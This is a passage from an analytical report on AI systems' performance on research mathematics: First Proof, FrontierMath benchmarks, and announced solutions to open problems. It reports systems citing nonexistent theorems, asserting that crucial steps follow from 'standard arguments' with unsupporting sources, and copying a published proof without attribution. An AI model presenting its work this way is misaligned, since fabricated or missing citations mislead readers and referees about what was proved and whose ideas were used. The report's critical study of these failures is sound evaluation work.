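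For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the smooth paper with a surface made of flat triangles. The map into space has to distort each triangle, shortening the edge that lies on the strip's boundary and lengthening the other two. The task is to prove that √3 is still the limit. The 2025 theorem doesn't apply, because real paper keeps its lengths, but the plan of its proof still works:

1. A topological argument supplies two straight segments across the strip whose images in space are perpendicular, lie in one plane and do not cross.
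2. Real paper would preserve the lengths of these segments. The new map makes them longer, which turns some equations in the old proof into inequalities.
3. Comparing the images with the trapezoid between one segment and its next copy along the strip shows that the strip must be longer than √3.
4. A slight change to the flat triangular band gives valid examples as close to √3 as one likes.

ProofCouncil, Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all passed by translating Schwartz's argument in this way. Momus applied the 2025 theorem directly to the distorted triangles and failed. Schwartz had expected that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might work for years. The passes therefore show that the systems could find the relevant paper and adapt its proof. Mathematicians do this constantly, but it is much easier than inventing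 the argument. ProofCouncil also added its own construction from six triangles, which surprised the referees.

Problem 4, from Larry Guth of MIT, had no such model to copy. It concerns maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that wrap the boundary onto the boundary once and never enlarge a two-dimensional area. Let the sides be R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₄ for the starting box and S₁ ≤ S₂ ≤ S₃ ≤ S₄ for the target. The task is to find a constant k > 0 such that, whenever R₁ ≤ kS₁, at least one of these holds:

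R₃R₄ > k·S₃S₄, or R₁R₂R₃R₄ > k·S₁·S₂^(1/2)·S₃^(3/2)·S₄

Maps that only stretch or shrink each side are easy to handle. The face with sides R₃ and R₄ goes to the face with sides S₃ and S₄, and its area can't grow, so the first inequality holds for any k below 1. Maps that bend and fold the box are harder. Guth's proof removes a rectangle from the target and studies the topology of what is left, which distinguishes this problem from a similar one that mathematicians had already solved.

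No system made substantial progress:

- ProofCouncil found some of Guth's ideas but not the main one. It admitted that it had no proof and reduced the problem to an inequality that it gave no reason to believe.
- Moonshot proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts.
- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers that matched the problem exactly, then deduced the result from it. The paper contains no such theorem.
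- Momus stated two inequalities that a simple check refutes. If both boxes grow by a factor c, the left sides grow by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so the inequalities cannot hold at every size.

Guth had needed only about two weeks, working on it a third of the time. Other contributors estimated how long their problems had taken or should take.

| Problem | Human effort | Proofs that passed |
|---|---|---|
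| 7, topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, geometry | Two weeks, part-time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, operator algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5, random processes | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattices | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

The problems that people solved fastest were also easy for the systems, but otherwise human effort was a poor predictor of how well the systems did. Two experts had spent months on Problem 6, yet both proofs that passed on it were essentially flawless. The estimates of human effort include false starts and time spent finding the right statement, which a system avoids when it is given the finished problem.

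An olympiad contestant usually knows which statement to prove, but six of the June problems didn't give the conclusion. Some asked whether an object exists, and Problem 5 said "prove or disprove". On these six, 12 of 24 submissions passed, compared with 5 of 15 on the four problems that stated the conclusion. The groups are too small and too different to show that problems without a stated conclusion are easier, but there is no sign that the stronger systems depended on knowing it. However, Momus tried to prove the wrong answer to Problems 1 and 8.

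### Skipped steps and missing sources

The referees repeatedly found proofs that gave great detail on the routine parts and little on the hardest one. In Problem 8, for example, the task was to determine whether a symmetry of one mathematical structure extends to a larger one. The contributors gave an advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of finding the right map, but only a 40–50% chance of verifying it clearly and correctly. No system passed, and the better attempts failed at verification. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote clearly about the easy material, then claimed that the crucial step followed from standard arguments and cited works that didn't support this.

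ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 8 relied on a "fact" that isn't in the literature. The referees think it is probably true but agree that proving it would take substantial work. On Problem 3, Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based their proofs on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources they cited. Moonshot's version of one lemma was false. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's version, even in a slightly weaker form, would settle an open conjecture.

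Errors of this kind are hard to find because a reader has to look up each cited result, work out whether it applies and sometimes try to prove it. Even experts can disagree about how serious a gap is. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the June submissions into a test for automatic graders, keeping only solutions on which the referees agreed.

Correct proofs had citation problems too. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 followed Schwartz's paper almost line by line in places and reused its labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. Moonshot cited two much older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. One of the referees, evidently Schwartz, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" there. Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in six of ProofCouncil's nine solutions.

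Poor citation can distort measurements of transfer. If a proof doesn't cite its source, readers may credit the model with an idea that it took from a paper. Experts in the field caught such an omission on Problem 2, but a similar one might go unnoticed in an area with fewer specialists.

By October the systems' citations had improved but were still often inadequate. First Proof (2026) reported that four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ten for ProofCouncil, which used the same model. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average marks for exposition.

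### Results in October

The October batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages, and the referees marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. A wrong proof could lose marks, while a blank or openly partial answer earned zero. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, a system should submit only when it estimates that its proof is more likely right than wrong.

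Five systems took part. OpenAI entered GPT-6 Astra with one call per problem, and Anthropic entered Siege, a workflow for Claude Opus 5.5. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind each system. The scores appear in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for mathematics.

| System | Main models | Web search | Passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with Claude and Gemini models | Yes | 9 | 60–98% |
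| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 7 | 40–89% |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 | 17–69% |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 | 11–60% |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | No | 0 | 0–28% |

The intervals show how little ten problems can establish. If a system passes on s of n problems, a standard 95% interval for its success rate on problems of the same sort is

(s + 1.92 ± 1.96·√(s(n − s)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

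With s = 0 and n = 10, the interval runs from zero to 3.84/13.84, or 28%. A system that solves one research problem in five would fail on all ten about 11% of the time. The formula assumes that the problems are a random sample, but the organisers chose them to cover many fields. The uncertainty about research mathematics in general is therefore larger.

ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be luck. The two systems' results differed on four problems, of which ProofCouncil passed three and GPT-6 Astra passed one, about geodesic boundaries. If a coin toss had decided each of the four, a split of 3–1 or wider in either direction would occur 62.5% of the time. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra's $36.

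First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil's count seems to include the missing Problem 6, since the referees passed six of its proofs, not seven. Chance could explain the rise from five to seven for OpenAI's models. The problems and the scoring also changed, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches. The longer limit on human proofs probably made the October problems harder, if anything, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

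Siege submitted proofs for five problems and withheld its answers to five others. Models in 2025 had rarely admitted that a proof had failed. The withheld problems included the one that ProofCouncil failed, which suggests that Siege's choice of what to withhold partly reflected difficulty. But three of the five submitted proofs (60%) passed, compared with 70% for GPT-6 Astra, which answered every problem. A reader of Siege's proofs would therefore not have seen a smaller share of bad ones.

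### Why Kimi K3 solved nothing

Humanize scored zero, with major errors in every proof it submitted, even though its base model, Kimi K3, does well on contests. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists Kimi K3 at 28 of 30 on an AIME test, and its two unofficial IMO scores, 35 and 42, are both above the gold threshold. The run cost about $2,000, so it wasn't short of computation. Reviewers who compared Humanize with older frontier models judged it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

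The harness may be partly responsible. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and another OpenAI model but passed on three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, so added software can make a good model do worse. In June, Momus's developers reported that timeouts had corrupted parts of its run. First Proof didn't test Kimi K3 with a plain prompt, so nobody knows how many problems it would have solved without Humanize. Still, a harness would have to be very bad to spoil every proof by a model that could otherwise solve half the problems.

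Generous olympiad grading can explain only a little of the gap. Cline's documented score of 35 included four complete solutions, and the AIME gives no partial credit. The number of attempts matters more, because Cline kept the best of several attempts at each IMO problem. Humanize could also try many times, but it had to choose which proof to submit without a grader's help. A model that sometimes finds a valid proof but can't recognise it would do much better on Cline's test than on First Proof's.

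Lack of specialist knowledge, which contests hardly test, is a better but incomplete explanation. Humanize also ran without web search, unlike the three systems with the highest scores. But Siege had no web search either and passed on three problems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, ran GPT-6 Astra offline in their own harness, Ansatz. Ansatz's built-in model verifier accepted proofs for nine of the October problems, the same nine on which ProofCouncil passed.

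No expert has graded those nine proofs, and two of the problems needed extra time after the initial limit, so Ansatz's result isn't comparable with the referees' scores. The result makes it unlikely that web search explains the whole gap, but it doesn't show how much of the literature Kimi K3 absorbed in training. According to Jiang and colleagues, four systems earned full correctness marks on two of the October problems, on rhizomic topology and hyperfield cubes. Those must be the four systems other than Humanize, which didn't pass on any problem. Kimi K3 therefore failed even on the easiest problems in the batch, including ones that Siege could solve offline.

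Contest scores may also understate how far Kimi K3 is behind. Suppose a frontier model solves 99% of contest problems and 70% of research problems, and a weaker model's odds of success are 21 times lower on every problem. The weaker model would then solve 82% of the contest problems, close to Kimi K3's share of the points in Cline's test, but only 10% of the research problems. It would fail all ten research problems 35% of the time. A general gap in ability can therefore produce both results, even if the weaker model has no special talent for contests.

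A special talent for contests could also produce them, and the October scores can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, an IMO score near the maximum is a poor guide to how a model will do on research problems. First Proof concludes that open-weight models trail closed ones by much more than the four months Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks in May. That conclusion is well supported for Kimi K3 in this harness, but one system is weak evidence about open-weight models as a group. The next batch, in January 2027, will test open-weight systems separately to find out how they fail.

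### Selection of the problems

First Proof screens problems against existing models, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Before the June test, contributors gave each candidate problem to versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. The organisers dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. None of these models solved any of the ten problems that remained.

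Such screening lowers the scores of models that resemble the screeners. It particularly disadvantaged Momus, whose base model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the test contained only problems that this model had already failed. The screening didn't use GPT-5.5 Pro, the main model in the other three systems, because OpenAI didn't offer it without data retention. This difference probably explains some of Momus's deficit. The effect on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was likely modest. If it had solved both of the discarded problems, its score would have been 7 of 12, or 58%, instead of 50%.

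Other selection rules make the problems easier than typical research. Every problem had a proof of at most 8 pages in June or 12 in October, and entrants knew this from the rules. Somebody had also already found a precise, provable statement, which often takes longer than writing the proof. A system that solves nine in ten of these problems could do much worse on research questions that haven't yet been turned into such statements.

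Within these limits, First Proof gives better evidence of transfer than the contests or final-answer benchmarks do. A system can't pass by recalling a stored solution or guessing a number, and the graders are specialists who don't know which system wrote each proof. The seven proofs by GPT-6 Astra show that a general model can now prove new research lemmas from a single prompt. But we can't tell from them whether practice on contest problems gave it this ability, because OpenAI's training also included much else.

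The test also leaves out the work of choosing a question. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving theorems, but they haven't yet made a concrete proposal for measuring how well AI systems do this.

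## Open problems and their success rates

Humans had proved each First Proof problem before any system tried it, but an open problem has no known proof, so a model that solves one cannot have memorised the solution. AI models have solved hundreds of open problems since May 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, which leaves little doubt that their ability reaches beyond curated test sets. Their success rate is much harder to determine, because most of the evidence comes from announcements, and companies rarely announce failures.

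### What announcements leave out

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that hardly anyone has gathered evidence about AI's research ability under controlled conditions. He lists four things that announcements tend to leave out: the failed attempts, the computing and repeated tries required, the amount of human help, and the overlap with earlier literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems.

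The first of the celebrated results, on the unit distance problem, shows why the failures matter. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 square grid has 180 such pairs, a little under two per point. The mathematician Paul Erdős knew that suitably scaled grids do slightly better, and in 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement does much better than those. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found an arrangement that does, using tools from algebraic number theory. Timothy Gowers says in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* that he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's top journals "without any hesitation."

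The model produced the proof while OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems, according to a company statement in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The proof shows that the model can do such work, but without the size of the collection, readers can't tell whether it succeeds once in ten tries or once in a thousand.

Problems listed as open have often been solved already without anyone noticing, so an AI's solution may duplicate published work. On Christmas morning 2025, the student Kevin Barreto announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own, number 333. Hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine reports that a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures listed as open and found solutions to 13, of which four were new and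 nine had been published and forgotten.

People can help a model with an open problem without supplying any mathematical ideas. Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they led it to believe that the problem was easier. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each draft until he had something that looked workable. An announcement that a model "solved" the problem leaves out this help.

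On 1 August, OpenAI presented ten results by an internal version of Astra, its next major model, on problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that they came with a 249-page manuscript and complete Lean proofs. According to OpenAI's text, reprinted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) took the figure to be just under $2,000 for each problem, which would make the total about ten times as high. He also noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, confirmed that the company had tried and failed to solve other major problems.

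It wasn't clear how much of the success was due to the new model, either. Within a day, Levent Alpöge had solved five of the ten problems with the already released Claude Fable 5, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI should have run its own older model as a control. Alpöge's test doesn't show that the two models were equal, though, because he already knew that a model could solve all ten problems, which OpenAI didn't know when it started.

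### Choosing the problems in advance

A benchmark can remove many of these doubts if its designers choose the problems in advance and report every attempt. Epoch AI's first such benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, began with 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Its contributors graded the problems by importance, from moderately interesting results to breakthroughs, before any model had solved one.

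A program checks the answers, so each problem must have an answer that is hard to find but easy to check. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients whose roots have the symmetry group M₂₃. Software can quickly test any proposed polynomial, but mathematicians have been looking for one for years. Epoch AI tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on the pilot set. The models could generally solve easier variants with known answers but showed little promise on the open problems, and they sometimes stopped working on a problem after identifying it as open.

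Like other benchmarks with checkable answers, this one leaves out most of research mathematics. It also includes problems on which no model can score because the desired object doesn't exist. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Epoch's estimate that these make up 10% to 40% of the set, which has since grown to 50 problems.

FrontierMath Erdős, from September 2026, instead requires a model to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean code that a checker accepts. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs erdosproblems.com, picked 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August. He chose those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and only included conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

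Bloom's choice matters because Erdős problems vary widely. He had previously criticised their use as a benchmark, since many of those that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He estimated that by August AI had solved only three to five problems of the new list's calibre.

Under Epoch's protocol, each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. A separate checker then confirms that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture and adds no assumptions. No human guides the model. The protocol therefore addresses four of the five shortcomings, and the use of open problems mostly addresses the other, although a solution can still rely heavily on published work.

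### Two out of 68

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. In Cline's test on the 2026 IMO, GPT-5.6 Sol had earned full marks and Claude Fable 5 had scored one point less, so near-perfect contest scores do not guarantee any success on problems like these.

The score depends a little on how Epoch calculated costs. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half the true ones. The unsuccessful attempts therefore cost between $545 and $572. Astra also solved a third problem during that run, but solving it actually cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it.

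Astra then made many more attempts, some with larger budgets or different software. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets with distinct sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
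| 548 | Trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Growth rates of edge counts | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other models solved none, and its repeated attempts make that lead more convincing. It solved Problems 74 and 126 on all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300. A model of equal strength would very probably have solved at least one of them on its single try, but four models failed on both. The totals alone are weaker evidence because the ranges for the long-run success rate overlap. The interval formula used for First Proof gives a range of 1% to 10% for a model that solves two of 68 problems, and zero to 5% for one that solves none.

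More attempts helped less than one might expect. Astra succeeded on 14 of its 20 attempts at the five problems in the table. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none of them. If success were mostly luck, the 14 successes would be spread over many more problems. At this level, the model seems either able to solve a problem or far from able to, with only a few problems in between.

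The extra attempts also show how much the failures cost. In the benchmark run, Astra's success rate implies an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The 14 successful attempts account for only $4,600 of that, and the cheapest success on each problem for only $1,600. A company could truthfully announce that its model had solved five important open problems with $1,600 worth of tokens, and outsiders would not see the other 99% of the spending.

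By 29 October, people and AI systems outside Epoch had raised the number of solved problems to 17 of the 68, according to the Adamczewski and Bloom benchmark's running list. The list includes solutions found with or without AI, and many of the 17 were among the results OpenAI released that month. Nobody knows how many attempts this took. But Bloom had picked the problems in August, so nobody could have chosen them to make AI look good. Solving a quarter of these hard, famous problems in about two months is better evidence of rapid progress than any single announcement.

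### What the solutions look like

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and is probably his oldest problem that was still open. The problem is to find how small the largest number in a set of n whole numbers can be if no two different selections from the set have the same sum. Powers of two meet this condition. For n = 4, they are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and their 16 possible selections produce the sums 0 to 15. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is only 7.

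For n numbers, the powers of two have a largest number of 2ⁿ⁻¹, or 0.5 × 2ⁿ. The best construction before 2026 reduced the largest number to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that it couldn't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction if n is large enough.

The proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, Problem 548, is short enough to outline here. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some pairs, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture, from 1962, is that a graph on n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree on k points (if n is at least k). For k = 3 the only tree is a path of two edges, and the claim is easy: if a graph has more than n/2 edges, two of them must share a point. For general trees, Astra counted the same thing in two ways:

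1. Put the n points in some order v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, and pick a later position j such that an edge joins v₁ and vⱼ. If the graph has m edges, there are 2m choices for the ordered pair of joined points, n − 1 positions for the second and (n − 2)! orders for the rest. The total is 2m(n − 1)!.
2. An induction shows that this total is at most C + (k − 2)n!. Here C counts the cases in which the points v₁ to vⱼ already contain a copy of the tree that starts at v₁.
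3. If the graph contains no copy of the tree, C is zero. Then 2m(n − 1)! is at most (k − 2)n!, so m is at most (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges must therefore contain the tree.

Mathematicians had proved many special cases in six decades without finding this argument. Bloom calls it surprisingly short and elegant.

Problem 126 also has a fairly short solution. Given n different whole numbers, how many primes must appear among the factors of their pairwise sums? Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that the number grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős wanted any improvement on that. Astra found three elementary proofs of a far stronger result, the best of which gives a lower bound of a constant times √n.

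Problem 571 seems different. Bloom considers its proof the hardest of the five and expects it to take some time to work out how the proof relates to earlier research on the problem.

### The burden of writing in Lean

A model can find a correct proof and still score zero on FrontierMath Erdős if it can't finish translating the proof into Lean. OpenAI's proof of the unit distance result is 18 pages long, and the Lean version that followed has 1.2 million lines. It is that long mainly because the paper cites a deep theorem in one sentence, but Lean's library didn't contain that theorem, so someone had to prove it from more basic results.

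Epoch AI describes formalisation as a separate project added to the research. A model with a $300 budget would have had no realistic chance of completing a project as large as the unit distance one, however good its ideas were. Epoch's score is therefore a lower bound on mathematical ability, and nobody knows how far below the actual ability it is.

The requirement also affects which solutions appear. An elementary argument uses little outside theory, so it takes little work to formalise, while an argument that depends on a large modern theory may use up the budget before reaching anything new. This probably helps explain why the two problems that Astra solved most reliably have elementary solutions. The results are weaker evidence of how well Astra can handle research that builds on such theories.

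### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. This time it also disclosed how many problems it had given its model, about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

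The success rate depends on what counts as a success. Of the 4,000 problems tried, 372 (9.3%) had results of some kind. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or 5.9% of all the problems tried, and another 27% as solved in special cases. Lean certificates cover 42% of the 372, or 3.9% of all the problems tried.

| Source of the count | Problems | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 Erdős conjectures | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
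| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 Erdős statements in Lean | 9 statements | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 conjectures chosen by Bloom | 2 | 3% |
| Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | The same 68 | 5 | 7% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000, chosen by OpenAI | 372 with solutions or progress | 9% |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | The same 68 | 17 | 25% |

The figures in this table are not directly comparable. DeepMind's nine statements, for example, belong to only seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider just four of those unambiguously solved. Epoch requires a complete Lean proof, while OpenAI also counts partial progress and prose proofs. Epoch's list is public, and a specialist chose its problems for their difficulty. OpenAI chose its own problems and used a different, unreleased model.

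OpenAI's higher rate may not mean that its problems were easier. Epoch credits the October release with solving "many" of Bloom's 68 problems. If that means seven or more, OpenAI's model did at least as well on Bloom's list as on the full 4,000. The company might have spent more effort on famous problems, or its own list might be just as hard. Leech and colleagues mention a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The October model is unlikely to be five times worse, so the choice of problems probably explains most of the drop from 45%.

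Most of the manuscripts are too new for experts to have checked. OpenAI withdrew three within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for frontier mathematics. Errors in one paper could also undermine other results in the release. One of the most important results, a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new papers that nobody had confirmed at the time.

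OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. It said that the most striking result, on the Riemann zeta function, didn't come from its standard procedure, so the figure of three hours per result probably doesn't apply to it.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes

That October result was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. How irregularly the primes occur depends on the zeros of the zeta function that lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the hypothesis says that these zeros are all on the strip's centre line. OpenAI's model ruled out zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on each side. Ignoring small factors, this limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to √x. For x = 10¹⁶, there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ primes, and the two limits are around 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

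Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis followed six weeks later. The communities that maintain Lean and its library certified that his code proves the library's own statement of the hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists the questions involved in certifying the code, such as whether the formal statement matches the usual one and whether the code exploits a bug in Lean. There is no paper; Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

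The proof is correct, but it is unclear how much of it to credit to the model. Torres cites a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's single prompts. By his own account, Alpöge began in an easier setting, then directed Claude towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports him as saying that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Nobody has tested whether a less expert user could have got the same proof from the same model, or whether Claude would have found it alone.

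Selection is less of a worry here than with most announcements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that one could always suspect AI of solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch. This is a good argument against the suspicion of cherry-picking, but one success doesn't establish a success rate, because AI could have failed on many other famous problems.

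Disclosure was better for an earlier attempt by Anthropic, for which Axios' *AI is changing math* reports the initial failure, the computing used and roughly what the humans contributed. After a first run on the Riemann hypothesis failed, employees told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. The model improved a related bound in a day and a half, using 31 million output tokens and about 60 subagents.

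The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can turn a smooth flow into one with infinite speeds. OpenAI proved in September that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution that needs no outside force on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof.

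### New results from older methods

Some of these results combine methods that mathematicians already had. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's October proof about the zeta function includes a new sieve (a tool for counting numbers such as primes), but that its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. Mathematicians have also borrowed techniques from AI proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that after the unit distance proof, Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

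Mathematicians routinely build on earlier work, so a result that does so still counts. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who in 2016 proved a weaker version of one of OpenAI's August results, says the new proof starts where his paper left off. It then gets past the limits of his strategy with tricks that he thinks specialists in other fields probably knew. When he tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier, it made little progress. So the stronger model contributed something beyond the published background, even if each of its tricks was already known.

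### Did olympiad training produce these results?

The order of events fits the idea that contest skill carried over. OpenAI's model reached gold-medal level at the IMO in July 2025, and another of its models disproved the unit distance conjecture ten months later. Some of the solutions also look like contest solutions. For the Erdős–Sós conjecture, Astra counted the same thing in two ways, which is one of the first techniques olympiad students learn in combinatorics.

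Neither observation is strong evidence either way. Double counting is also common in textbooks and research papers, so a model could have learned it without contest training. The Lean requirement favours elementary arguments, so the resemblance to contest solutions may come partly from how Epoch tested the model. General improvements in training could also explain both kinds of success.

OpenAI's descriptions suggest that olympiads played no special role. The company said that the unit distance result came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system trained specifically for mathematics. Its IMO team had made a similar claim about its methods in the interview with Sequoia Capital. But a general-purpose model's training could still have included a huge number of contest problems. OpenAI hasn't published what the training contained, and Tao describes the inner workings of such models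 as a "corporate secret".

To find out, a laboratory would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training included contest problems, then test both on a list like Bloom's. The testing would cost about $20,000 per model, but only a few companies could afford the training. Academics could run the comparison with small models, but both would almost certainly score zero. Even with frontier models, success rates are around 3%, so a list of 68 problems could reveal only a very large difference. OpenAI could probably detect a smaller one with its 4,000 problems, since a rise from 6% to 9% would be 120 extra solutions.

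It is also too early to judge how original the successes are. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that, as of July 2026, even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and it describes building new theory from scratch as the next significant step. The proofs since then might contain new theory, but mathematicians have to understand them before they can tell, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of code. AI systems have solved important open problems, sometimes from a single prompt. Rough success rates exist for a few lists of problems, but not for open problems in general, and the results can't show how much practice on olympiad problems contributed.

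## Reasoning outside mathematics

A model that proves new theorems isn't necessarily better at chemistry, programming or planning an experiment. The cleanest way to test whether mathematical training helps elsewhere is to train a model further on mathematics alone and then test it on other subjects. Researchers have done this with small models. With frontier models, outsiders can only test the finished model, on tasks that experts are willing to grade.

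### An index of transfer

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight models that developers had trained to reason. They compared each one with its starting model, the version before that training, on 12 benchmarks in three groups:

- Mathematics: MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the English mathematics problems in OlympiadBench.
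- Other reasoning: graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and healthcare exams (HeadQA).
- Tasks that need little reasoning: answering questions about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following instructions (IFEval) and telling facts from inventions (HaluEval).

For each benchmark they calculated the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the starting model's score. A rise from 10% to 15% counts as 0.5. If ΔR is the average relative gain in a group, the index of transferability to other reasoning is

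TI_other = 100 × ΔR_other / ΔR_math

The index for the third group, TI_non, has ΔR_non as its numerator instead. An index of 100 means that a model improved as much on the other tasks, in relative terms, as it did in mathematics. A negative index means that it got better at mathematics but worse at the other tasks.

The full list of indices covers 15 models, nine trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates written solutions, and six by reinforcement learning. All nine SFT models got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six reinforcement-learning models got better. The two groups differ less clearly on other reasoning tasks. Fourteen of the 15 models improved on them, and two of the reinforcement-learning models have lower indices (10 and 16) than most of the SFT models.

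The list can't show that the training method caused the difference. Seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that could already follow instructions, while all six reinforcement-learning models started from raw base models. A model that already follows instructions can lose more of that ability during further training.

### The same problems, two kinds of training

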